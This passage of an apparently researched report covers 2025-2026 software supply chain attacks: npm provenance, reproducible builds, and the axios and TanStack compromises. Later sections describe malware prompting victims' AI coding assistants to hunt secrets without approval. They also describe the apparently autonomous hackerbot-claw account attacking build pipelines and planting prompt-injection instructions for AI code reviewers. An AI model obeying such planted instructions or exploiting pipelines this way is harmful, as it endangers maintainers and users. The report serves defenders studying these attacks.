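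Accounts differ on how far the flaw reached. A Bloom researcher quoted in The Hacker News' *GitHub Tightens npm Publishing After Flaw Left 1,500+ Packages Vulnerable to Hijacking* (2026) said that npm relied on the name at least until the repository had published its first release. That would limit the problem to arrangements that maintainers had set up but never used, which the new expiry rule addresses. Zorz mentions no such limit and notes that GitHub has not said whether the fix also covers arrangements that had published before the change.

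Bloom reported the flaw on June 6. GitHub confirmed it three days later but did not announce the new rule until October 2. Bloom says GitHub did not answer six follow-up messages sent after early July. Bloom does not know whether anyone used the flaw in an attack during those four months.

### Reproducible builds and Thompson's compiler

Users who rely on provenance have to trust the build service, but reproducible builds let other people check its output. A build is reproducible if anyone who starts with the same source code, tools and instructions gets a bit-for-bit identical file. Outsiders can then compare their own builds with the official one, much as SolarWinds now compares its three builds.

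Most software is not reproducible at first, because build tools put the current time into the files they produce or process files in whatever order the disk lists them. Debian's volunteers have spent over a decade removing these differences between builds, and can now reproduce most of its packages in tests.

The case for doing this goes back to *Reflections on Trusting Trust* (1984), the Turing Award lecture by Ken Thompson, one of the creators of the Unix operating system. Thompson described a tampered compiler, the program that turns source code into something a machine can run, which added a backdoor whenever it compiled the Unix login program. A reviewer could have found this by reading the compiler's own source code, so Thompson also made the compiler recognize when it was compiling a new version of itself and put both changes into the result. He could then delete every trace from the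 source code, and each new compiler built with the old one would still add the backdoor. He concluded, "You can't trust code that you did not totally create yourself."

Thompson's argument is a reason to compare builds, but if every party uses the same tampered compiler, they all get the same bad file and the hashes match. David A. Wheeler worked out an answer he called diverse double-compiling. It uses a second, unrelated compiler to build the suspect compiler from its source code, then uses the result to build that same source code again. If the suspect compiler has not been tampered with and its build is reproducible, the final file will match it exactly. To go unnoticed, an attacker would have to corrupt both compilers in compatible ways.

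Other projects shrink the part of the build that nobody can inspect. In 2023, the GNU Guix operating system project showed that it could build its software starting from a 357-byte program, which is short enough for a person to read in full. The first steps still depend on an existing machine and operating system.

Reproducible builds and provenance work well together. SLSA allows a build service to produce signed provenance by rebuilding a file after its release, so a project could get some of the benefit without changing how it makes its releases.

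### What each control would reveal

The table covers five kinds of attack, on the assumption that someone performs each check. "Signing" here means a signature on the file, without provenance.

| What happened | Signing | Provenance | Reproducible build |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Someone altered the file in transit** | Yes. The file no longer matches what the maintainer signed. | Yes. The file's hash differs from the one in the record. | Yes. Rebuilding the source code gives a different file. |
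| **An attacker uploaded a package with a stolen publishing token** | Only if the signing key was separate from the token. A signature that the registry adds to every upload will cover the fake too. | Yes, if users expect provenance. The token alone cannot make the official pipeline sign for a file that it did not build. | Yes, unless the attacker also changed the public source code. |
| **An authorized maintainer added malicious code** | No. The maintainer is entitled to sign. | No. The record is accurate, though it helps investigators trace the change. | Not if the code is in the public source, since everyone builds the same malicious program. It can expose code that the maintainer slipped into the release alone. |
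| **An attacker compromised the build pipeline** | No. The pipeline signs whatever it has built. | Sometimes. An accurate record shows if the source was wrong, but an attacker who controls the build service can sign a false one. | Yes, if others build on separate machines with sound tools. |
| **A user installed a package with a deceptive name** | No. The attacker signs their own package correctly. | Not by itself. The record correctly points to the attacker's repository, which an alert user might notice. | No. The attacker's source code rebuilds perfectly. |

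Provenance can expose some attacks on a build pipeline, but it helps less than people often assume. In the 2018 attack on Webmin, a server management tool, the attacker made the build machine use altered source files. SLSA says accurate provenance would have identified them. In the SolarWinds attack, the intruders controlled the build machine, so provenance would have been of little use unless the build service had SLSA Level 3 protections.

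Deceptive package names suit an attacker with AI agents, because an agent can invent thousands of them and publish a package under each one with valid provenance.

The conference talk *From 0 to SLSA Level 3* lists forged files and mismatches between source code and artifact among the things SLSA catches well. For suspicious dependencies, it says only that SLSA helps people investigate.

### Who publishes provenance, and who checks it

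According to PyPI's review of 2025, over 50,000 projects used trusted publishing, and more than a fifth of that year's uploads were made through it. About 17% of uploads came with an attestation. This is respectable adoption for voluntary measures, but most uploads had neither.

The figure for npm is harder to interpret because it counts everyone who could use trusted publishing, and many of them may not. In April 2026, GitHub's *npm trusted publishing now supports CircleCI* (2026) said that the feature covered "a large majority of npm publishers by CI provider", meaning by the build service they use. npm has pushed maintainers toward trusted publishing by making tokens less convenient. In December 2025, it began revoking its oldest type of token, and new tokens that allow publishing now last 90 days at most. Some other package managers are further behind. At the end of November 2026, Braden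 was still proposing trusted publishing for Swift's package manager, which supported only long-lived credentials.

Installation tools make little use of existing provenance, and neither npm nor pip requires it by default. npm users can run a separate command to check signatures and provenance after installing. npm 12 still does not require provenance by default, since every new default in GitHub's *Upcoming breaking changes for npm v12* (2026) restricts something npm used to do automatically.

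Some tools verify packages by default. Debian's installer rejects package lists that lack the distribution's signature, and the Go programming language's tool checks public packages against a public log of hashes. Verification is easier for both than for npm. Debian signs for everything it distributes, so users need only a few keys. Go's log only has to show that everyone is getting the same code, not who should have written it.

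npm would have to decide what to do about packages that have no provenance for innocent reasons. It generates provenance automatically only when a public package comes from a public repository through GitHub's or GitLab's build service. Packages that come through CircleCI don't get it, and maintainers can turn it off. A tool that refused everything without provenance would therefore block a great many legitimate packages. A gentler rule would be to warn users when a package that used to have provenance suddenly arrives without it, which would catch many stolen tokens.

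AI agents make the lack of default checks more serious because they install so many packages. Bloom estimates that agents install about 70 packages a month on a typical work computer and close to 350 on a developer's machine, not counting dependencies. Bloom sells protection against this sort of risk, and its figures come from its own monitoring of dozens of organizations. *npm Trusted Publishing flaw left 1,500 packages open to attackers* (Adebayo, 2026) also reports that Bloom blocked a customer's agent from installing one of the packages exposed by the npm flaw, although nothing suggests that the package was malicious. npm displays provenance on each package's web page, which a careful developer might check before installing, but an agent that installs packages directly has no reason to open that page.

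## Axios and TanStack: malicious npm releases without and with valid provenance

In two attacks on npm in the spring of 2026, attackers published malicious packages, first without valid provenance and then with it. On March 31, they used a maintainer's account to publish malicious releases of axios, a JavaScript library, by hand. npm installed the malicious release in the main series even though it, unlike the legitimate ones, had not come from the project's pipeline. On May 11, attackers got their code running inside the release pipeline of TanStack, a set of libraries for building web applications. The resulting malicious packages had valid provenance, so checking it would not have stopped a user from installing them.

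### How attackers took over the axios maintainer's account

Programs use the axios package to send requests over the web. *Re* (Solar Designer, 2026), a post to a security mailing list, reproduces much of what axios's lead maintainer, Jason Saayman, wrote after the attack. About two weeks beforehand, someone posing as the founder of a real company contacted Saayman. The attackers had copied the founder's likeness and the company's branding, and they invited Saayman to a Slack workspace. The workspace had channels that shared LinkedIn posts, and it had what he presumes were fake profiles of the company's staff and of other open-source maintainers.

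They then arranged a video meeting, which several people seemed to attend. Saayman saw a message that something on his computer was out of date. He installed the missing item, assuming it was related to the meeting software. The item was a remote access trojan, which lets an outsider control a computer.

Saayman had two-factor authentication turned on and at first could not explain how the attackers got into his npm account. Adventures in Nodeland's *Why “Trusted Publishing” Can’t Save Us from Social Engineering* (2026) quotes his later explanation that they had enough access to take over his browser sessions. Two-factor authentication protects the login, so it does little against someone who controls a computer that is already logged in.

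The newsletter's author maintains part of Node.js and says the same campaign targeted him and several other maintainers of heavily used packages. He was busy and found the request a bit strange, so he didn't install anything. He admits he might have done so if he'd had more time that day.

The axios attackers gained publishing access in about two weeks by deceiving someone who already had it, whereas Jia Tan spent more than two years earning the right to publish XZ.

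Google's analysis, *North Korea-Nexus Threat Actor Compromises Widely Used Axios NPM Package* (Larsen, Lenz and colleagues, 2026), attributes the attack to a group that Google calls UNC1069, which is financially motivated, linked to North Korea and active since at least 2018. The malware was an updated version of a backdoor that the group had used before, and the attackers' server had received connections through a VPN node that the group had also used. The overlap in servers is stronger evidence than the malware, because attackers can copy each other's tools. Microsoft attributes the attack to a group it calls Sapphire Sleet, according to *Axios npm Supply Chain Compromise* (thomaspark20).

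Saayman said the deception resembled a campaign Google had already documented, in which UNC1069 used AI for social engineering. Google's analysis of the axios attack does not describe an AI agent, and a few patient people could have done everything in Saayman's account.

### Three hours on npm

The attackers first published a package with a name resembling that of a well-known encryption library. At 00:21 UTC on March 31 they released axios 1.14.1, which changed little from the previous version except to add a dependency on that package. Endor Labs searched all 86 files in the release and found that none used the package. The dependency was there only so that npm would run the package's install script, which downloaded a trojan. At 01:00 the attackers released version 0.30.4 with the same dependency, for people still on the older 0.x series.

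Estimates of the number of people at risk vary widely. Larsen and colleagues give typical weekly downloads of over 100 million for one affected release and 83 million for the other. Willison (2026), in *Supply Chain Attack on Axios Pulls Malicious Dependency from npm*, gives 101 million for the whole package, so Larsen and colleagues' two figures probably shouldn't be added together. Datadog Security Labs' *Compromised axios npm package delivers cross-platform RAT* (2026) gives over 3 million, far below both other sources. At 100 million downloads a week, there would be about 1.8 million in an average three-hour period. Far fewer machines probably received the malware, because lockfiles keep many projects on older versions.

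The post-mortem says npm removed the malicious releases at 03:15, Google's analysis puts the end of the attack at 03:20, and Datadog Security Labs puts the removal at about 03:40. SecureLayer7's *Axios NPM Supply Chain Attack* reports that the first confirmed infection came 89 seconds after publication, but gives no source for that figure. The figure is plausible because build pipelines install packages around the clock.

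The attackers made mistakes that limited the damage. Datadog found that the Linux trojan sent the attackers a list of the victim's files and then crashed if it was running in a container or a build pipeline, where many installations happen. The Windows version set itself to restart at every login but never called its main function.

According to Trend Micro, automated scanners flagged the attackers' package as malware at 00:05, six minutes after its malicious version appeared and 16 minutes before the first axios release that depended on it. npm still accepted that release. If npm had held back new releases that depended on a newly flagged package, the attack would not have reached any axios users.

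*How we caught the Axios supply chain attack* (Desimone, 2026) describes another warning, which came from a tool Desimone says he built in an afternoon at the security company Elastic. The tool watched the 15,000 most downloaded packages for new releases and asked a language model whether the changes from the previous version looked malicious. It had been running on his laptop for three days when it flagged axios 0.30.4. He had seen no false alarms, but three days is a short trial, and he had told the model to report only cases it was confident about.

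When Desimone tried to report the attack, his email to npm's security address bounced and npm's security portal gave an error, so he asked for help on social media. Elastic also filed a private advisory with the axios project at 01:50 (Elastic, 2026).

The attackers also controlled Saayman's GitHub account and used it to delete other people's public reports. According to the post-mortem, this began at around 01:00, while Datadog dates the deleted reports to 02:19 and 02:32. A second maintainer tried to intervene but could not lock out the stolen account because it had more permissions than his. He contacted npm directly, which got the releases removed.

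### The missing provenance was visible

Users could have seen signs of the compromise in npm's public records at the time. Datadog compared npm's entries for the last good release, 1.14.0, and the malicious one that followed, 1.14.1. The entry for 1.14.0 listed GitHub's build service as the publisher and had a field confirming that the release came through trusted publishing. The entry for 1.14.1 had no such field and listed Saayman's personal account as the publisher, with an email address that had changed since the previous release. Endor Labs also found that every legitimate 1.x release had come through the pipeline. Willison noted that no matching release for 1.14.1 had appeared on GitHub.

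The axios project had set up trusted publishing for the 1.x series, but npm still accepted releases published by hand. The older 0.x series relied on a long-lived token. *Post Mortem*, a summary of the project's account of the attack, lists publishing through the pipeline among the planned changes. This will help only if the project also blocks the other ways to publish, and an attacker with full control of the lead maintainer's accounts might be able to restore them.

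The installer pnpm, an alternative to npm's own, has an optional rule that refuses a version with weaker evidence of its origin than earlier releases had, as pnpm's *Mitigating supply chain attacks* explains. The rule was already available in November 2025, when Кочан's *pnpm 10.22* announced a way to exempt particular packages from it. Anyone who had turned the rule on should have been unable to install axios 1.14.1, which lacked that evidence. But Datadog, Google and Desimone do not credit a provenance check with finding or blocking the release, and the tools that raised the alarm looked at what the code did.

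The attack prompted others to add such a check. According to SourceForge (2026), npq, a program that examines packages before installation, could detect what its developers called a "provenance regression" by April 7. They gave axios as the example.

Such rules are optional partly because legitimate releases sometimes lose their provenance. aube's *Trust policy downgrades* lists innocent reasons, such as a maintainer publishing a fix for an old version by hand, or a project automating one series of releases and not another. Axios was an example, because its 0.x series still used a token. A tool that compared every release with the package's best one could have blocked good 0.x releases along with the bad one, and a user accustomed to overriding it might have done so on March 31 as well.

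Adventures in Nodeland draws a more pessimistic lesson from axios, arguing that provenance is "worse than useless" once an attacker controls the maintainer's computer, because it makes malware look credible. The newsletter says the malicious release had valid provenance, but the registry's records contradict this. The argument works better as an account of what the attackers could have done instead. With Saayman's accounts, they might have added the same dependency to the official repository and let the pipeline publish it with valid provenance. However, the change would have been publicly visible, and a rule requiring a second maintainer's approval could have stopped it.

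### The Shai-Hulud worms

The TanStack attack was part of a series of attacks by the Shai-Hulud worms, malicious programs that spread themselves. *TanStack and the provenance gap* dates the first to September 15, 2025 and says it hit hundreds of packages. According to AlgeriaTech, it stole passwords and other secrets and posted them publicly on GitHub, unencrypted. A second version followed in November and created more than 25,000 malicious GitHub repositories. Its victims included the software companies Zapier, PostHog and Postman.

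A worm of this kind steals credentials and uses them to infect the packages its victim maintains. A long-lived npm token on the victim's machine is enough. This is why GitHub advised maintainers to replace tokens with trusted publishing after the 2025 worms, according to Datadog Security Labs' *Decoding The Github Recommendations For Npm Maintainers* (2026).

TanStack was following that advice when the worm reached it. heise's *Supply chain attack on TanStack* (2026) reports that the security company Socket dates the start of the campaign, which the attackers call "Mini Shai-Hulud", to April 29, 2026, and suspects a criminal group called TeamPCP. The packages compromised early on included some related to the software company SAP and, according to Semgrep's *Children of Shai-Hulud* (2026), PyTorch Lightning, a machine learning package on PyPI.

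### How malicious code got into TanStack's pipeline

TanStack published a detailed account on the day of the attack, and traeai's *Postmortem* reproduces it. That morning, a stranger proposed a change to the project's code. One of TanStack's automated checks ran the proposed code, without requiring anyone's approval, to measure how it affected the size of the finished program. The code left poisoned files in a cache of downloaded components that the project keeps to speed up later jobs.

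The release pipeline used the same cache. Almost eight hours later, a maintainer accepted an unrelated, legitimate fix from someone else, which started the pipeline. The pipeline loaded and ran the poisoned files. The malware then obtained the short-lived credential that npm gives to trusted pipelines and published infected packages at 19:20 UTC. Another accepted change started the pipeline again, and a second batch followed at 19:26. The two batches contained 84 malicious versions, two for each of 42 packages.

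TanStack failed to keep outsiders' code from affecting files that its release pipeline trusted. Its automated check ran the untrusted part in a separate job with restricted permissions, but those restrictions did not cover the cache. Security researcher Adnan Khan had described this kind of attack in 2024, and TanStack had never audited its checks for the unsafe arrangement that let the outsider's code run.

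The attacker did not need to deceive a maintainer, or to win anyone's trust as Jia Tan did. According to TanStack, they only combined techniques that other people had published. This is worrying because AI agents can cheaply find known weaknesses across many repositories and combine them. TanStack's account gives no evidence that an agent took part in this attack. The malicious change carried the name "claude", which is also the name of Anthropic's AI model, but TanStack says that the attacker made up that identity.

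### What the TanStack attestations truthfully said

The attestations on the malicious packages stated that the build ran on one of GitHub's own machines, belonged to TanStack's official repository, and followed the release instructions on the project's main branch. In a reply to criticism of its standard, SLSA (2026) confirms that all of this was accurate. The malware was running in that pipeline when it requested a signature, and the signing service could not distinguish its request from a legitimate one.

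A user would naturally have concluded from these claims, wrongly, that TanStack's release process had produced the packages. The malware had broken the project's tests, so the pipeline skipped its publishing step, and the malware sent the packages to npm directly. Both pipeline runs ended with the status "failure".

All seven checks on the photo-renaming program in the previous section would have passed here. Reading the source code would not have helped either, because the official repository contained only the harmless fixes that maintainers had accepted. An independent rebuild could have exposed the difference between that source and the published packages, if TanStack's builds were reproducible.

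Several news reports said the packages had provenance at SLSA's Build Level 3. SLSA says npm's built-in provenance reaches only Level 2. Level 3 requires builds to be isolated, so that one build can't plant files in a cache that another build uses. SLSA says a platform that enforced this would have prevented the attack.

SLSA has an interest in blaming the platform, but its standard does contain this rule, and the TanStack attack clearly broke it. But to reach Level 3 on GitHub, a project must replace its own build instructions with a shared set, which, as SLSA admits, moves trust to whoever controls those instructions. Level 3 also does not check whether a project's automated jobs start safely, so a stranger's code could still run and steal other credentials.

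SLSA suggests a simpler check that was possible at the time, which is to alert whenever a failed pipeline run publishes a release. Such an alert would have exposed the attack within minutes. TanStack had no alerts on its own releases, and the usual tools for verifying provenance do not check whether a run succeeded. TanStack acknowledges that an attacker who avoided breaking the tests would not have triggered this alert.

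### How long detection took and how many packages the worm reached

According to TanStack's summary, an outside researcher detected the malicious versions within 20 minutes, but its timeline puts the public report at about 19:50, roughly 30 minutes after the first batch and 24 minutes after the second. The summary credits a researcher at StepSecurity, while the timeline credits someone else. Half an hour is still fast for volunteers and outsiders, given that FireEye took about nine months to find the SolarWinds backdoor.

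Removing the packages took longer because npm does not normally let maintainers withdraw a version that other packages depend on. TanStack could not delete most of them itself, so it marked them as unsafe and asked npm's security team to remove them. TanStack says this adds hours during which people can still install the malware.

Counts of affected packages differ mainly because people counted different things. The figures for TanStack alone are firm, as GitHub (2026), in its security advisory, also gives 84 versions of 42 packages. The worm then spread to packages from other organizations, including the AI company Mistral and the automation company UiPath, and estimates for the whole wave vary:

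- Kennedy (2026), in *Shai-Hulud compromises the TanStack ecosystem*, counted more than 160 package versions on npm.
- NewMaxx (2026), in *Mini Shai-Hulud May 11 Wave (CVE-2026-45321)*, reported at least 169 packages and 373 versions across npm and PyPI, and warned that the numbers were still moving.
- SLSA gives more than 170 packages.
- ZeroHunt's *Signed Is Not Safe* cites a count by Socket of 416 malicious artifacts on npm and PyPI together.

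These figures conflict less than they appear to, because some count packages and others count versions. About 170 packages with two or more malicious versions each would come to between 350 and 420 versions. ZeroHunt adds to the apparent conflict by describing Kennedy's figure as a number of packages, although Kennedy was counting versions.

### What happened to OpenAI and Grafana Labs

Both attacks affected OpenAI. In the axios attack, a job that OpenAI used to sign its Mac applications downloaded the malicious release, according to Adventures in Nodeland. OpenAI traced this to a mistake in the job's setup, which did not pin a component to an exact version and had no cooldown on new packages. In response, it replaced its signing certificates and began to speed up work on its defenses against supply chain attacks, including cooldowns and software to check where packages came from.

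The TanStack worm arrived six weeks later, before OpenAI had finished rolling out the new settings. OpenAI's *Our response to the TanStack npm supply chain attack* (2026) says that the malware reached two employees' computers, neither of which had those settings. From there the attackers got into a limited number of internal code repositories and took some credentials. OpenAI brought in an outside forensics firm and reported finding no evidence that the attackers had reached user data or production systems, altered its software or used the stolen credentials.

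The repositories also held certificates for signing OpenAI's applications on Windows, macOS, iOS and Android. Someone with a stolen certificate could have signed a fake ChatGPT app as OpenAI, so the company replaced the certificates and re-signed its applications. Mac users had until June 12 to update. OpenAI did not cancel the old Mac certificate at once because that could have stopped people from opening genuine apps. In the meantime, it worked with platform providers to block new notarization under the old certificate. Notarization is a separate approval from Apple, and macOS blocks apps without it by default, so a stolen certificate alone would not have fooled most users.

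OpenAI says the new settings would have prevented the download. The cooldown probably would have, since researchers had identified the malicious packages within about half an hour and even a one-day wait would have been long enough. The software that checked provenance would have been much less likely to prevent it, because the packages' provenance was valid.

Grafana Labs, which makes software for monitoring computer systems, had little time for any response that depended on detection. The malicious code ran on its build machines at 19:21, about a minute after the first packages appeared, according to the company's *Post-incident review for TanStack npm supply chain ransom incident* (2026). Grafana Labs replaced the credentials it believed the malware had taken, but missed one. Three days later, an attacker used it to start copying the company's code repositories, and then demanded a ransom.

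Grafana refused to pay. It scanned 1,200 repositories for tampering, and the security firm Mandiant found no evidence that anyone had altered the code Grafana delivers to users. The copied repositories, which were exposed through one overlooked credential, contained some business contact details.

### What provenance still contributed

Defenders of provenance claim that it reduced the number of ways attackers could get in and made these attacks easier to trace. The evidence for the first claim is better.

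TanStack says that the attacker did not steal any npm tokens. The attacker needed three separate weaknesses, whereas the 2018 ESLint attacker needed only a reused password. According to the post-mortem on traeai, the TanStack attack would have failed if any one of the three had been missing. SLSA says that Level 2 provenance still stops an attacker from passing off a package built elsewhere as TanStack's, as long as users check the provenance. Trusted publishing can also slow a worm, because it is harder for the worm to spread through a maintainer who has no stored npm tokens.

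But axios shows that restricting one way to publish does little good if another remains available. TanStack had the same problem. It said an attacker could have targeted the credentials of any of the seven people listed as maintainers of its npm packages.

The second claim is plausible but harder to test. TanStack's team identified the route into the pipeline by 21:30, about 100 minutes after the public report. GitHub's advisory, published shortly after midnight UTC, listed the two pipeline runs responsible. Investigators would have known where to start from the attestations, which identified the repository and release instructions. But the researcher who raised the alarm described a suspicious dependency in the packages, and GitHub keeps records of pipeline runs whether or not anyone publishes provenance. TanStack does not say that the attestations saved it any time.

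The malicious axios release had no provenance, which was a clue to its origin. The registry's records showed that someone had published it by hand, which ruled out the official pipeline as its source, but they could not show how the attacker had got into the account. On the first day, Willison thought a token had leaked and Saayman suspected a recovery code. The method became clear only when Saayman later described the fake meeting.

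In its post-mortem of the attack, TanStack complained that once a project sets up trusted publishing, nobody reviews individual releases, and any code that runs in the pipeline can publish. It proposed either reviewing each release manually or checking which step of the pipeline a package came from. According to heise's *After cyberattacks*, the project has since made its caches stricter and allowed only core maintainers to change its automated jobs. The team also discussed refusing all code proposals from outsiders, but disagreed about the idea because many open-source maintainers started out by sending one.

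## Criminal campaigns that used AI agents

Attackers used AI in several supply chain attacks in 2025 and 2026, but they generally did more damage with stolen credentials than with AI. In some attacks an AI model chose what to do, in some it only wrote the malicious code, and in others it was a tool the victims were using. Most of the evidence comes from security companies that sell defenses. They could usually see the malicious code, the public build logs or the stolen data, but not the attacker's computer, so they often had to guess how much the AI had done.

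### s1ngularity: malware that asked victims' AI assistants for help

Nx, a tool for building JavaScript projects, has about 6 million installs a week. *S1ngularity*, Strumpflohner's post-mortem for the project, reports that attackers published malicious versions of several Nx packages on npm on August 26, 2025. An automated check on the titles of proposed changes let strangers run commands with the project's own permissions. The attackers used this flaw to start the publishing pipeline with altered instructions and steal its npm token.

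An old GitHub default made this easier by giving automated jobs write access to the repository. GitHub had switched to a safer default in February 2023, but only for new repositories.

The packages stayed on npm for four hours. They had no provenance, so the Nx team could tell that they hadn't come from its pipeline. But npm still let people install them, as it did with axios seven months later.

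The packages' install script collected passwords and tokens and posted them in a public GitHub repository under the victim's account. It also looked for AI coding assistants from Anthropic, Google and Amazon, and prompted any it found to search the machine for sensitive files. The script ran the assistants in modes meant to skip requests for the user's approval.

Because the malware published its results, outsiders could measure how well this worked. GitGuardian's *The Nx s1ngularity Attack* (2025) found that 33% of the affected machines had an AI assistant. The malware tried to use one on 366 machines, but the assistant wrote the requested list of files on only 95 of them. Wiz's *s1ngularity's Aftermath* found assistants on about half of victims' machines. It says the AI search produced stolen data in under a quarter of cases, but doesn't make clear whether that is a share of all victims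 or only of those with an assistant. Neither company could see victims whose data never reached GitHub.

GitGuardian suggests that many assistants refused to help, but Wiz's breakdown shows that refusals were only part of the reason searches failed. Anthropic's Claude refused almost a quarter of the time, and Google's Gemini less often. Almost a quarter of the Gemini searches failed because, by default, it could not search outside its working folder. Other assistants had no credit left or weren't set up properly, and many searched only Nx's own folder and found nothing sensitive. The attacker reworded the request during the attack, and one new wording led to more refusals.

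The AI search added little even when it worked. Wiz found fewer than 100 valid secrets in the 20,000 files it looked at, while the whole attack leaked more than 2,000. The attackers then used stolen GitHub tokens to make victims' private repositories public, apparently with a simple script. Wiz counted over 6,700 of these repositories, and GitGuardian counted 10,767. Almost 90% of the leaked GitHub tokens still worked more than a day after GitHub had taken down the stolen data.

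The attack on Nx is the best-documented criminal case in which AI chose actions, though the AI contributed less than any other part of the attack. Nx has since moved to trusted publishing and now requires a person to approve every release.

### hackerbot-claw: an account that called itself an agent

In February 2026, a new GitHub account named hackerbot-claw began attacking public build pipelines. Its profile described it as an autonomous security research agent running on Claude Opus 4.5, an Anthropic model, and included a request for cryptocurrency donations. It looked for automated jobs that outsiders could use to run their code with the project's permissions. A similar weakness let an attacker into TanStack that May.

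Sharma (2026), in *hackerbot-claw*, published the first report for StepSecurity, a company that sells protection for build pipelines. He lists seven targets:

| Target | Result | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| awesome-go, a popular list of Go software | The attacker's code ran and stole a token that could change the repository | Build logs |
| Akri, a cloud computing project | The attacker's code ran | Build logs |
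| Trivy, a security scanner | The attacker took over the repository | Build logs and the owner's disclosure |
| A Datadog code scanner | The attacker's code ran but did no harm | Datadog's own investigation |
| A Microsoft AI project | The attacker's code probably ran | An unexplained delay of over two minutes in the build log |
| RustPython, a version of Python | A command ran but failed before it could fetch the main malware | Build logs |
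| ambient-code, an AI platform | The attack failed | The AI reviewer's recorded reasoning |

Sharma's report gives the number of successes as four, five and six in different places. Judging by the table, this is probably because four are well supported, while Microsoft and RustPython could each be counted or left out. Wiz later credited the account with seven successes, which is too many even if both are counted.

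Datadog's account, *When an AI agent came knocking* by Hamsen, Serrania and Tafani-Dereeper, shows most clearly how limits on permissions contained the damage. The company uses a language model to review every proposed change. It raised an alert 33 seconds after the first malicious change arrived, but the attacker's command had already run. That attempt failed, but a second one 18 minutes later succeeded, and the attacker added a harmless change on a side branch. Company-wide rules kept the attacker from altering the main code or the labels that mark releases, and the job that ran the attacker's command had no important secrets to steal.

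The account also tried to manipulate other people's AI agents. It planted instructions for a Claude-based code reviewer at ambient-code and a Claude-based tool that sorts bug reports at Datadog. Claude noticed the instructions and ignored them both times. Sharma concludes that this was the only defense that held in the campaign, but that overlooks Datadog's rules. Ambient-code's reviewer also lacked the tools to change files, so it could have done little harm if it had followed the instructions.

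Hamsen and colleagues warn against relying on a model to spot such tricks. They cite an estimate that an attacker, who can automate the attempts, would have a 21.7% chance of fooling Claude Opus 4.6 in 100 tries and a 58.4% chance of fooling the smaller Haiku 4.5 in ten.

It is not certain that hackerbot-claw was an agent. *Active Exploitation of Weak GitHub Actions Configurations* (Robinson, 2026), an advisory from the Open Source Security Foundation, calls the campaign autonomous. Upwind's *hackerbot-claw Operation Review* says no human operator was needed, but also that the campaign was probably the work of a penetration tester (someone who attacks systems to find their weaknesses). Neither Robinson nor Upwind could see what instructions the model had received, or whether a person was approving its actions. The account made six attempts on awesome-go over 18 hours and refined its approach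 each time. An agent would behave this way, but a person using AI could have done the same.

The motive is also unclear. The account left jokes in Trivy's repository and told the owners they were now safe. But whoever held the stolen token also deleted years of Trivy's releases and uploaded a suspicious code editor extension, which a well-meaning researcher would have had no reason to do.

### prt-scan: hundreds of attempts and few successes

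On April 2, 2026, a security researcher publicly reported a much larger campaign against the same kind of weakness. Wiz's *Six Accounts, One Actor* traces the campaign to March 11 and attributes six GitHub accounts to one attacker, who sent well over 500 malicious proposals. The last account sent more than 475 of them in 26 hours. SafeDep's *prt-scan* reports at least 256 from that account, but it covers only April 3.

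Wiz analyzed over 450 of the attempts and found that fewer than 10% succeeded. Most of the successful attacks hit small hobby projects and exposed only short-lived GitHub credentials. Some losses were more serious, including keys for Amazon's and Cloudflare's cloud services. The attacker also published malicious versions of at least two npm packages that shared a maintainer.

Larger projects, including Sentry and NixOS, blocked the attack with simple rules. They required approval before a newcomer's proposal could trigger the automated jobs, limited who could start the jobs, or ran them only when certain files changed. The attacker also made basic mistakes, such as building several stages of the malware to need permissions that the stolen tokens usually lacked. Those stages would usually have failed even on an unprotected project.

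Wiz believes AI wrote much of the code, partly because the attacker sent proposals so quickly. That is weak evidence, because an ordinary script can send them just as fast. Wiz's other two reasons are stronger. By the last wave, the attacker was adapting the malicious files to each project's programming language and conventions, whereas an earlier wave had used the same script everywhere. Some of the errors also look like a language model's, such as adding a Rust file to a Python project.

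AI probably wrote code for prt-scan, but it's much less clear that AI chose the campaign's actions. Wiz describes the attacker's software as "agentic", but a fixed program that used a model to generate one file per project could have left similar traces.

Wiz estimates that the campaign produced dozens of compromises despite its low success rate, and an attacker who understood GitHub's permissions better would have done more with each one.

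### From Trivy to LiteLLM through stolen credentials

The attack on Trivy may have had the most serious consequences of anything hackerbot-claw did. Many projects run Trivy in their build pipelines to check for known vulnerabilities, often in jobs that can also read passwords and publishing tokens. In March 2026 a criminal group called TeamPCP used this to get from one project to the next:

1. On March 19, TeamPCP entered Trivy's systems with credentials that should no longer have worked. NopalCyber (2026), a security company, says that they were still valid because an earlier effort to replace Trivy's credentials had missed some.
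2. The group published a malicious version of Trivy.
3. The build pipeline of LiteLLM, a Python library that lets programs use AI models from many companies, automatically downloaded that version. According to JFrog's *Popular litellm Python package is the latest victim*, the fake scanner then stole the pipeline's credentials.
4. On March 24, the group used them to publish two malicious versions of LiteLLM on PyPI.

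Snyk's *How a Poisoned Security Scanner Became the Key to Backdooring LiteLLM* reports that these versions were available for about three hours and that LiteLLM gets roughly 3.4 million downloads a day. At that average rate, there would be about 425,000 downloads in three hours, though many projects would have been pinned to older versions.

The campaign extended beyond LiteLLM. Semgrep's *Hackers Supply Chain Attack Moves From npm to PyPI* says TeamPCP also used credentials from the Trivy attack to poison two build components from the security company Checkmarx. Datadog's *LiteLLM and Telnyx compromised on PyPI* (2026) links the same campaign to a worm on npm and to malicious releases of another Python package, telnyx, on March 27.

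JFrog and Snyk state the link to LiteLLM as fact, while Semgrep calls it likely. The earlier link, between hackerbot-claw and TeamPCP, is weaker. The incomplete replacement of credentials was probably part of the cleanup after hackerbot-claw's attack three weeks earlier, but that does not show that the two worked together or that one passed credentials to the other.

Each of these steps used a working credential or a download that the victim's pipeline made automatically, so TeamPCP didn't need AI for any of them. If hackerbot-claw was an agent, AI may have helped start the chain, but the rest was ordinary credential theft, despite LiteLLM's connection to AI.

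Several ordinary precautions could have stopped one compromise from leading to the next. Trivy's owner, Aqua Security, could have revoked every credential that the first attacker might have reached. LiteLLM could have pinned the version of Trivy it used, or run the scanner in a job with no access to publishing credentials. Trusted publishing would also have helped, unless the scanner ran in the same job that published releases. In that case, the malware could have requested its own credential, as happened at TanStack.

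NopalCyber also cites an FBI warning from July 2 that criminals were likely to use credentials stolen in such attacks long after the theft. Anyone whose pipeline ran the malicious Trivy therefore has to replace the pipeline's credentials, even if nothing seems to have happened since.

### Amazon's evidence on North Korea and AI-written packages

In the summer of 2026 Amazon published two findings that news reports tended to merge. MeriTalk's *Amazon Links North Korea to Open Source Software Attacks* reports that the first, from July 29, linked compromises of four npm packages, including axios, to one North Korean group. The attacks took place between March 2025 and March 2026, according to eSecurity Planet's *Amazon Links Four npm Supply-Chain Attacks to North Korea’s Sapphire Sleet* (2026). Amazon had medium confidence in the link, which it based on the attackers' servers and shared tactics.

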